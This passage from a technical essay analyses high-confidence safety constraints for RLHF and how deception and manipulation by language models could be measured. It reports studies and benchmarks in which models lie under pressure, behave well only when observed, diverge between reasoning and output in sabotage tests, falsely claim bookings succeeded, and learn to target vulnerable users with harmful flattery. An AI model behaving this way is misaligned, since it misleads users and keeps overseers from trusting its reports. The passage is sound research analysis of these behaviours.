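where B is the training batch size, m is the number of safety prompts (4,000 in the main experiments), and t₁ and t₂ are the multipliers from Student's t-test, both about 1.3 at δ = 0.1. The second term of K is twice the margin that the safety test will use. The first is much larger. If B counts the 128 answers in one training step (16 prompts on each of four processors, with two answers per prompt), K is about 0.5, while the margin in the safety test is only about 0.02 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, training would aim for an average cost 5 points below the limit, although 0.2 points would be enough to pass.

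A Lagrange multiplier, λ, again enforces the limit. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and the algorithm favours the one with the higher combined score. This score is the answer's reward minus λ times its harm score, minus a further term for the spread of harm scores. The last term also penalises very safe answers, because they widen the spread just as very harmful ones do. At K = 0.5, an answer whose harm score is two standard deviations below average gains nothing from being safer.

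In the safety test, the candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes a t bound on the average cost. As printed, the algorithm compares this bound with 0, whatever the limit τ is. If τ is −9, it could accept a model whose average cost is −1. The proof also treats each cost as an unbiased estimate of g, which is true only when τ = 0. Subtracting τ from every cost before the test corrects both the algorithm and the proof.

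### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three language models, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran the whole algorithm 30 times, each time on 1,000 training examples resampled from their data, and scored the resulting models on a large held-out set. None of the 30 models had an average harm score above the limit.

Zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with the guarantee, which permits a failure rate of up to 10%. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, only just below that limit. They are not fully independent, because bootstrap resampling draws every training set from the same pool, so any peculiarity of that pool affects all of them.

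The result is also weak evidence about the safety test, because every candidate passed. Without the test, the algorithm would have returned the same 30 models and had the same failure rate of zero. A more informative experiment would have used a limit that some candidates exceeded and counted how many of those the test let through. The paper also reports no failure rate for Safe RLHF on the same training sets.

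A second experiment varied the limit, τ. The researchers trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, kept 4,000 more for the safety test, and set τ to 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF returned a model within the limit all five times. Safe RLHF met the first three limits but failed to meet −9 and −12, the kind of failure a held-out test is meant to catch. The researchers ran each method only once per limit, so the experiment can't establish a failure rate for either, as they acknowledge for Safe RLHF.

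Both experiments define success by the cost model's scores. For an outside opinion, the researchers showed pairs of answers to another language model. They describe this judge as GPT-4, and the appendix specifies gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version. It compared the answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 unseen prompts, with the order of the two answers randomised:

| Language model | Question for the judge | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
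|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Which is less harmful? | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Which is more helpful? | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Which is less harmful? | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Which is more helpful? | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The advantage on harmlessness is modest. For Llama3.2-3B, it is 46 wins to 29, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two methods were equal. For Qwen2.5-3B, that probability is about 10%. The advantage on helpfulness is clearer.

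The safety test can only accept or reject a model, so these wins aren't evidence that it improves one. HC-RLHF's stricter limit during training could explain the lower harm, in which case Safe RLHF might do as well with a lower threshold. A stricter limit wouldn't be expected to make answers more helpful, so something else may also have differed. One possibility is the optimiser, since HC-RLHF uses a variant of REINFORCE and the original Safe RLHF used PPO.

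### What the theorem bounds

HC-RLHF's main theorem gives the usual Seldonian guarantee for the average cost. Its proof relies on the t bound's normality assumption, which could be a poor approximation if a few answers have extremely high costs. The proof also assumes that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as those in the data.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem bounds only the average of C. Any harm that C misses adds to the proxy error, which δ doesn't cover.

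A cost model's error rate can be estimated. On test data from the original Safe RLHF, the three cost models ranked 74% to 76% of pairs the way the crowdworkers had. They matched the safe-or-harmful labels 96% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the other two. The labels were also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time. Dai and colleagues relied less on any one cost model by training a separate one for evaluation and asking people to judge the final answers. Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train the candidates, test them and produce most of the evaluation, with no human judges.

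That reuse matters because training also favours harmful answers that the cost model mistakenly gives low costs. The HC-RLHF appendix warns that optimising a learned reward hard can raise the score while the real quality falls. The same risk applies to the cost, which is also a learned score. Held-out prompts don't help, because the cost model makes the same mistakes on them.

Using an average creates a separate problem, since very safe answers can offset very harmful ones. Suppose 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and the other 5% have a cost of +50. The average is −7, so the model meets an upper limit of −4 even though one answer in twenty is extremely harmful by the cost model's measure.

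In a follow-up paper, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) scored the answers of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B before any safety training. The average harm score was about 0, but 45% of the answers were scored as harmful. A very similar model could therefore satisfy a limit of τ = 0 on the average score.

A user could avoid the averaging problem by limiting the share of answers with a harm score above zero. But this works only if a score of zero separates safe answers from harmful ones.

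### Where zero lies

For HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues drop the terms that Dai and colleagues added to Safe RLHF's loss for labelled answers, and train C on the preference pairs alone. They describe those terms as artificially inflating the scores of harmful answers and deflating those of harmless ones. The terms do have that effect, but they are also the only part of Safe RLHF's loss that ties zero to a human judgement. Without them, nothing in HC-RLHF's stated loss places the boundary between harmful and harmless answers at zero.

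The preference loss depends only on the difference C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻), where y⁺ is now the more harmful answer. Adding any constant b to all the scores changes nothing, since

(C(x, y⁺) + b) − (C(x, y⁻) + b) = C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻).

Suppose a language model has an average cost of 3 under some cost model, which violates a limit of τ = 0. Subtracting 5 from every score gives a new cost model that fits the preference data exactly as well, but the language model's average cost is now −2, which satisfies the limit. The zero point is therefore not identifiable from preferences, in the sense used in the previous section.

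The two answers in a pair always share a prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's harm scores also leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 4 on a question about explosives may therefore not represent the same level of harm as a 4 on a question about baking. The comparisons show which of two answers to a question is worse, but both answers may be harmless or both may be appalling.

A trained network does output definite numbers, so something settles the constant. The random starting weights of the last layer and the details of training all play a part. Safe RLHF's appendix contains another candidate, a regularisation term

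μ·E[C(x, y)²],

which discourages large scores. Its weight μ was 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the next two. Because the preference loss leaves the constant free, even a small weight would settle it, at the value that makes the average score of the training answers zero.

HC-RLHF adopts Safe RLHF's hyperparameters except where it states otherwise, but it also describes the loss as strictly the standard preference objective, so it is unclear whether the term was present. If it was, "cost ≤ 0" means roughly that a model's answers are no more harmful, on average, than the answers in the training data, many of which were harmful.

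The 2026 follow-up fits this reading, since it also describes a standard preference loss and its starting model had an average cost of about 0. If the same was true in the HC-RLHF experiments, a limit of τ = 0 required little more than that training not make the model worse, which would help to explain why all 30 candidates passed. A stricter limit such as −12 requires a lower cost, but it is still measured from a zero point whose meaning is unknown. The zero point also affects the paper's claim that 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers were safe, because the researchers counted an answer as safe when its cost was below zero.

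One remedy is to calibrate the scores on answers that people have labelled, either during training, as Dai and colleagues did, or afterwards. Calibration would also express the constraint in terms people can interpret. The proxy error defined earlier is a difference between two rates, but an average cost of −7 is not a rate. Nobody can say how large the proxy error is until someone works out what share of answers is harmful at a given average cost.

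Another remedy is to drop the absolute limit and compare the new model with the old one, as in the insulin experiment:

g(θ) = E[C | θ] − E[C | θ₀] + margin.

If both models answer the same prompts, any constant added to the harm score cancels in the difference between their scores, even if the constant varies by prompt. A user could then claim with confidence that the average harm score has fallen by at least the margin. The limit is still lax if the starting model is poor, and more than half of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful.

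### After HC-RLHF

The 2026 follow-up makes such a comparison with the starting model, using the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model's cost is no higher than the old model's at any quantile, from the safest answers to the most harmful. Writing Q(q) for the cost at quantile q, the constraint used in training is

∫₀¹ max(0, Q_old(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

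with κ = 10 in the experiments. This adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile where the new model is worse, so a large gain on ordinary answers could hide a loss on the worst ones. The authors accordingly state that the promised reduction in risk holds in full only if the new model is worse nowhere. They can also give more weight to the high-cost quantiles.

By the cost model's scores, five of RAD's seven weightings produced a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF (94% to 97%, against 93%). On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, gpt-4o-mini chose RAD's answers over Safe RLHF's more often than the reverse for five weightings, though for three of those the difference was within the variation between training runs. RAD is less exposed to the zero-point problem because a constant added to every score cancels, but constants that differ between prompts generally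 don't, since the quantiles pool answers to different prompts. RAD drops the held-out safety test, so it has no confidence level.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and instead balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. This could suit users who can't retrain a model, but the balance still depends on what the cost measures.

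*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) gives a guarantee about the true reward, which is a stronger kind of claim than a bound on a learned score. Its algorithm, POSTPI, starts from a policy chosen by the user and a set of human preferences. With probability at least 1 − δ, it avoids returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward, even though it never observes that reward. Because the guarantee is relative to the initial policy, it needs no zero point.

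The researchers tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, not on language models. Any guarantee of this kind also needs an assumption about how people's preferences reflect the true reward. Researchers can build that relationship into a simulation, but people may prefer a language model's answer because it has misled them. A dataset of their preferences would then record the deception as an improvement.

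## Deception as a constraint

A constraint on deception needs evidence other than people's preferences. A user must decide which answers count as deceptive before choosing that evidence.

### Deception, error, lying and concealment

Imagine a used-car dealer puts an AI assistant on its website and gives it the repair record of every car. A customer asks whether a car has been in a crash. The record lists one, but the assistant replies, truthfully, that the car passed a full inspection last month. The customer concludes that the car has never been in a crash.

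*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining deception by AI systems as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates and tests this definition. If the assistant mentioned the inspection to make the customer think there had been no crash, it deceived the customer even though it said nothing false.

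Suppose the customer then asks when the manufacturer recalled this type of car, and the assistant gives the wrong year because its training data was wrong. The customer again ends up with a false belief, but this time the assistant shares it, so the answer is an error rather than deception.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. By this definition, the inspection answer is not a lie. A lie can also fail to deceive anyone, since the customer may see through it.

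Concealment means withholding information. If an assistant declines to reveal what the dealer paid for the car, the customer lacks that information but hasn't been led to believe anything false. Concealment becomes deception when the assistant withholds information in order to lead the customer to a false conclusion, and the customer reaches that conclusion as a result.

### Belief and intention in a causal game

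People draw these distinctions by assuming that speakers have beliefs and intentions. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention in terms of behaviour, using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs influence one another.

In these games, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The outcome is the reason if the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy, provided the outcome would happen anyway.

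Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own type and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

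In the equilibrium they examine, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. Leaving a defender alone earns the target 0.9 on average, while attacking would earn 0.1. The signaller's payoffs explain why it defends even when it is weak:

| Signaller | Action | Target's response | Signaller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | No attack | 1 + 2 = 3 |
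| Weak | Defends | No attack | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Weak | Retreats | Attack | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Weak | Retreats | No attack, guaranteed | 1 + 2 = 3 |

When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The target acts as it would if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The signaller intends the target's decision, because if it were sure the target would not attack, it would switch to the honest policy and earn 3 by retreating. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, since it would defend whatever it observed. All the conditions for deception hold, although neither player has made a statement.

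The behavioural definition of belief has the odd consequence that the weak signaller doesn't believe it is weak either, even though it has observed this, because the observation doesn't affect what it does. The definition can only detect beliefs that affect an action.

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train signallers that don't deceive. Their method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts one with higher reward only after checking every possible setting of the game and finding no deception in any. Shielding found the best honest policy in both of their games. An older method removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. This stops the signaller from teaching the target as well as deceiving it, so the method worked in the war game but failed in the second game, where the signaller could get reward only by informing the target.

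Shielding resembles a Seldonian safety test with a limit of zero, except that it uses a fallback policy instead of returning NSF. For games too large to check exhaustively, Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling the settings, which would turn the check into an ordinary sample estimate. The policy of always defending deceives in 10% of games, so a test with a 5% limit and a thousand sampled games would almost certainly reject it.

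The check is possible because the researchers wrote down every payoff, fixed the target's policy, and could compute what each player would have done in other circumstances. A tester has none of this for the car dealer's assistant. The tester could tell the assistant that the customer has already bought the car and see whether it mentions the crash. But that would show how the assistant responds to a description of a sale, which is weaker evidence about its reasons.

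### Deception and confusion about goals

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) describes a different kind of deception with a story about two robot gardeners whose owners both want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha has come to understand beauty as geometry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and explains this openly. Beta understands what its owner wants but has a different goal, a garden that takes little effort to maintain. It plants native flowers when its owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards.

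Alpha is an example of goal drift, and Beta of deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different goal behaves as its overseers want while they are watching. Let H be the goal the human intends, A the system's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O whether anyone is observing (1 if so, 0 if not). Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much one variable reveals about another. In goal drift, I(H; A) is low, so the system's goal reveals little about the intended one. In deceptive alignment,

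I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0),

so behaviour reveals much less about the system's goal when someone is watching.

Beta also deceives its owner under Ward and colleagues' definition. But if the car dealer's assistant gave every customer the misleading inspection answer, whether or not anyone was monitoring it, that would be deception under Ward and colleagues' definition and not under Young's, which requires a change in behaviour. Young's distinction is more useful for explaining why a model misbehaves. A model that flatters its users may have learned that agreement is the goal, or it may have the correct answer and agree anyway to win approval. Young points out that these two cases can look the same to an observer and need different remedies.

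However, Young's measure has a basic problem as a constraint function, because mutual information between goals and behaviour requires goals that vary. In a single trained model with one fixed goal, A does not vary, so both sides of the inequality are zero. The measure could describe a population of models, but g has to assign a number to each model. Young also acknowledges that nobody can observe a language model's goal directly, and proposes starting with a simple simulated agent whose goal researchers could infer from what it has learned to value.

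Under Ward and colleagues' definition, each interaction either is or isn't deceptive, and a safety test needs this kind of yes-or-no result. Four kinds of evidence could serve as a proxy for that result. A good proxy would classify the inspection answer as deceptive and the wrong recall year as honest.

### False statements

The simplest estimate uses questions with known answers. Each false answer counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. The constraint function g is the underlying rate of false answers minus a limit.

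A limit on false answers gets both cases wrong. It passes the inspection answer, which is true but misleading, and flags the recall year, which is false but which the assistant believes. It also treats a lack of knowledge as dishonesty. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The limit would therefore tend to favour the models that know most.

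False answers can become more common as a model's knowledge improves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that lets a model abstain. Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was 6% higher because it attempted more questions. Neither number measures whether the model was trying to mislead.

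The estimate works better if the tester supplies the facts. If the assistant's prompt includes a repair record showing a crash and the assistant says that the car has never crashed, it probably isn't doing so out of ignorance, although it may have misread the record.

### Contradictions under pressure

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate lies from errors by comparing a model's answers to different prompts about the same fact. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a definite answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from the falsehood. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally.

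The neutral answer stands in for the model's belief. The researchers put the main question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. A second language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the two positions. An example counts as a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one. So

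g(θ) = Pr(answer under pressure contradicts neutral answer) − limit.

This handles the recall year correctly, because the assistant gives the same wrong year both times. It still misses the inspection answer, which MASK would class as evasive rather than as a lie because it takes no clear position on the crash. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one participant acknowledged that lies of omission are also classed as evasive, even though they affect what the user believes.

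MASK also misses a lie that a model tells in both settings, because the two answers agree. It misses confident guesses too, because if a guess changes from one neutral prompt to the next, the benchmark records no belief and therefore no lie. The user may still be badly misled about how much the model knows. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it.

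MASK can also count honest answers as lies, because Ren and colleagues build an intention to mislead into the scenarios and don't check for it separately. A model that is openly playing a part can therefore appear to lie. For this reason, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a modified version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play. The dishonesty rate on that version was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Changing the grading changes g, so these rates are not comparable with scores on the original benchmark.

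Lying was common on the original *MASK* benchmark in early 2025, with rates among ten prominent models ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Many later models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, lists honesty scores from about 42% to 96%, including 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 when it reasons before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 5, released in July, lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview.

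Honesty in these scores means only the absence of a recorded lie, so they overstate how often models openly told the truth. Scale Labs reports that between 25% and 35% of responses were evasive or came from models without a clear belief. A model with a score of 95% may therefore have openly told the truth in only 60% to 70% of cases.

Ren and colleagues compared the automatic grading with hand-assigned labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, and its admissions and denials of lying matched the grading in 83.6% of the clear cases. Both results support the claim that MASK measures something close to lying. But an overall agreement rate doesn't separate missed lies from false alarms, and a user needs the rate of each to correct the measured rate of lying. The errors can't be spread evenly across models and kinds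 of answer, because no model could score 96% if one in seven non-lies counted as a lie.

xAI has used MASK as a condition for release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the company's criterion of a dishonesty rate below one in two and argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That criticism is fair where the concern is models that deceive their developers for their own ends, because MASK's scenarios supply the motive to lie. According to the post's LessWrong version, xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company justified the release by the model's weaker capabilities and intended use for coding, whereas a Seldonian algorithm with the same limit would have returned No Solution Found (NSF).

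### Judging whole transcripts

A person or another model can label each entire conversation 1 if it appears to contain deception and 0 if it doesn't. Then g is the rate of 1s minus a limit.

This is the only one of the four estimates that can directly apply the full definition. A judge with access to the repair record can see that the assistant knew about the crash and avoided mentioning it. Without the record, the inspection answer looks harmless. The recall year example has the opposite risk, because a judge who knows the right year may take an honest mistake for a lie. Showing the judge the model's neutral answers would help the judge tell the two apart.

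In Anthropic's automated audit, a model judges about 3,200 investigations per audited model, most of them containing many conversations. The judge scores "unprompted intentional deception of human users" separately from important omissions and from false claims to have finished a task. The last two are often easier to verify. If a coding assistant says that it ran the tests, the judge can check the commands in the transcript without guessing at the assistant's intention.

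Two features of the audit would have to change before a safety test could use it. The judge gives scores on a scale up to 10, and, as with harm scores, an average doesn't show how often deception happens. The 3,200 investigations come from about 1,600 starting instructions, each used twice, so they provide less evidence than 3,200 independent investigations would.

Some judges also read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The UK AI Security Institute did this in tests where a model continues a task in which it appears to have already begun sabotaging safety research. In results that Anthropic reproduces, reasoning and output diverged in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5 and 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5. This divergence is useful evidence of concealment, but a model can also mislead without stating that intent in its reasoning.

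### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that examines a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers build one by recording activations during answers they know to be honest or dishonest and fitting the classifier to separate the two groups. The probe then scores new answers, and the constraint function g is the share that score above a chosen threshold, minus the maximum share allowed.

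A probe might catch a lie that a model tells consistently, which comparing the model's answers cannot do. Whether it catches the inspection answer depends on what it learned from its training examples. A probe trained on false statements may pass the answer because it contains no false statements, while one that has learned to detect an intent to mislead would flag it. The recall year should pass if the probe tracks what the model believes. If the probe has learned to detect uncertainty, it may flag honest guesses.

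Some evidence suggests that activations carry the necessary information. Ren and colleagues measured how a model's activations differ when it is told to be honest and when it is told to be dishonest, then trained two small Llama-2 models to shift their activations in the honest direction. Honesty on MASK rose by 6.6% in one and 13.1% in the other, but both still lied. So the difference in activations is related to lying but is far from fully explaining it.

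Anthropic has gone further with a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. A model searched these descriptions for signs of thoughts that Opus 5 had not expressed, and people reviewed the findings. In some cases, Opus 5 had made up facts while its activations represented them as fabrications. The descriptions can therefore help distinguish an invented answer from a sincere mistake, which is impossible from the answer alone. But the search covered mainly an early version of the model, and only transcripts that other monitors had flagged, so it can't establish how often the method misses a deception or raises a false alarm.

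False alarms matter most when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, the probe flags about 2.9% of all answers, and roughly two-thirds of the flagged answers are honest. A model that never deceived would still have a measured deception rate of 2% and would fail a 1% limit. Correcting the measured rate requires knowing both of the probe's error rates on the model being tested. The uneven results of Johnston's anomaly detectors are a reason to doubt that error rates from one model apply to another.

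### A constraint an algorithm can enforce

The contradiction rate is the most practical starting point. Measuring it requires no judgement about intentions, it doesn't count sincere mistakes as deception, and a program can compute it over thousands of answers. A user could require, with δ = 0.05, that a model contradict its own neutral answer in at most 5% of the situations on a stated list.

Even this modest limit is hard to meet at present. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 904 MASK examples. Mythos Preview's score implies that it contradicted itself 4.6% of the time. At that rate, 904 examples would give a t bound of 5.7%, and the algorithm would return NSF. The same rate would pass only with about 7,400 answers.

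The user could collect those answers by running each situation several times, which would support a claim about the average over the listed situations. To make a claim about new situations of the same kind, the user would need a larger random sample of situations, because ten answers to one prompt are little evidence about any other prompt. In both cases the user would still have to measure the automatic grader's errors on the candidate's answers.

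A model that never takes a position never contradicts itself, so evasion needs its own constraint. A 10% limit on evasive answers would rule out such a model and also restrict answers like the one about the inspection. But it would penalise harmless refusals too, and judging by Scale Labs' figures, many current models might fail it. The two constraints would also have to share δ.

A better addition for misleading truths would measure what readers come to believe. The tester puts a fact such as the crash in the prompt, shows the model's answer to a reader, and asks the reader whether the car has been in a crash. The constraint would limit how often readers get this wrong. It would count the model's careless answers along with its deceptive ones, but a customer who buys a crashed car is harmed either way.

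All of these constraints apply only to the situations the user has listed, and a model that recognises those situations as tests may behave differently in others. The constraints also don't cover lies about facts the tester can't supply or verify. If a model gives the same false answer to every question about such a fact, the tester can't tell from its answers whether it is lying or mistaken, which is the identifiability problem again.

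## Manipulation as a constraint

An AI assistant can steer people into bad decisions without giving them any false beliefs. Suppose a streaming service uses one to handle cancellations, and a subscriber who hardly ever watches asks to cancel. If the assistant truthfully tells her that the price will halve next month, that is rational persuasion, because it gives her a reason she can weigh. If it falsely claims that she will owe a fee for leaving, it deceives her. If it truthfully says that her children will be upset, and brings this up each time she repeats her request until she gives in, it manipulates her by wearing her down.

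*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. It treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Coercion restricts people's options but leaves their reasoning intact, as when an assistant simply refuses to cancel a subscription.

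A constraint on deception therefore covers only part of manipulation. The test proposed for the car dealer's assistant, which checks what readers come to believe, would detect the invented fee but not the use of guilt.

### What a transcript can show

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

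A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of how the system's actions affect people and how people affect the reward. If the streaming company rewards its assistant for every subscriber who stays, the diagram has a path from the assistant's words through the subscriber's decision to the reward, so the assistant has an incentive to influence that decision. The evidence for this incentive comes from the training setup, not from transcripts. An incentive doesn't prove that the system learned to act on it.

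Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A single transcript rarely shows this unless the model writes out its plan. Many transcripts are better evidence because they can reveal patterns that chance explains poorly, such as the assistant switching to flattery whenever appeals to guilt fail.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A transcript shows whether the assistant disclosed that its job was to retain subscribers, but not what the subscriber noticed. Researchers also disagree about how much covertness matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes a hidden objective in its definition of manipulation, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying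 on it can backfire. For example, a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it.

Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of harm under which an action harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. We can't tell from the subscriber's last message whether that is the case, because harm usually happens after the transcript ends.

A transcript does show a model's tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check each of Gemini 3 Pro's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. Gemini was discussing public policy with human participants and had a covert goal of changing their minds. When it was also told to use the cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal.

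A user could turn this into a constraint function by subtracting a limit from the share of replies that contain a cue, and a safety test could enforce it today. The judge's errors would add to the proxy error, as they do for deception. Some cues are legitimate in context; for example, a doctor may have good reason to frighten a smoker. The count also doesn't measure whether the tactics affected anybody.

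### An effect inside a person

Let h(θ) be the harm a subscriber suffers after talking to model θ, and h(θ₀) the harm she would have suffered after talking to some comparison assistant θ₀. The effect on her is

h(θ) − h(θ₀),

and nobody can observe both terms, because she has the conversation only once.

Comparing her with her earlier self doesn't solve this, because people change without anyone manipulating them. Many changes are also good, as when a news service brings someone up to date. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but these require deciding what "without the system" means. For a recommender system, it could mean random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform, and each gives a different estimate.

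The harm may also appear late. A subscriber who agreed to stay might feel fine about it until the third bill.

Asking her is unreliable, because the conversation that changed her decision may also have changed her opinion of that decision. The same bad reasons that persuaded her to stay may lead her to say she is glad she did. People can also misunderstand how a system influenced them, and asking about it can prompt them to say that it did. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month. The system can't alter an answer given before the conversation. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so a departure from the earlier answer doesn't prove manipulation.

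### Training on users' approval

If manipulated people report that they are satisfied, training a model to satisfy people could teach it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model on both groups.

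Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for things like theft or drug use. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. In another version, half the users were gameable and both kinds opened the conversation identically, so the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. When the only visible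 difference was a favourite colour, the model learned to use it to tell the two kinds apart.

A constraint on the average user does not prevent this kind of targeting. A model that harmed all of the vulnerable 2% and nobody else would pass a 5% limit on harmful conversations. It would fail a separate limit for vulnerable users, but the tester would have to know who they are, and the model may have learned to identify them by a marker that nobody thought to check.

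Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them. They also mixed in safety data, which had little effect on the therapy chats even when it made up 75% of the training data. Scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity often barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

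All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them reward harm. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it does so with real people.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the model can't see what each user wants. They trained a Qwen model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts asking whether the poster was in the wrong, taking the community's verdict as the correct answer. Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters whom the community had found at fault. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of training users who wanted this reassurance.

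Asking for honesty gave posters no measurable protection. Across the models trained with the most validation-seekers, the rise was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 for those who did not. When training revealed each user's goal, the model mostly targeted the validation-seekers instead. A constraint on the average would detect the general rise more easily than the targeting. Zhang and colleagues measured only what the model wrote, so their result is evidence of flattery, not of any effect on readers.

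Companies learn from real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares love reactions, thumbs up and thumbs down from users of Meta AI by how well each predicts that a new user will still be active in the second week. A manipulative assistant could also keep users active that long. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in a live product, reports that models of user reactions were too easy to exploit to serve directly as a training signal, partly because users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers used these models only as additional scores for ranking possible replies.

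### Persuasion in randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure influence without asking people whether anyone influenced them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

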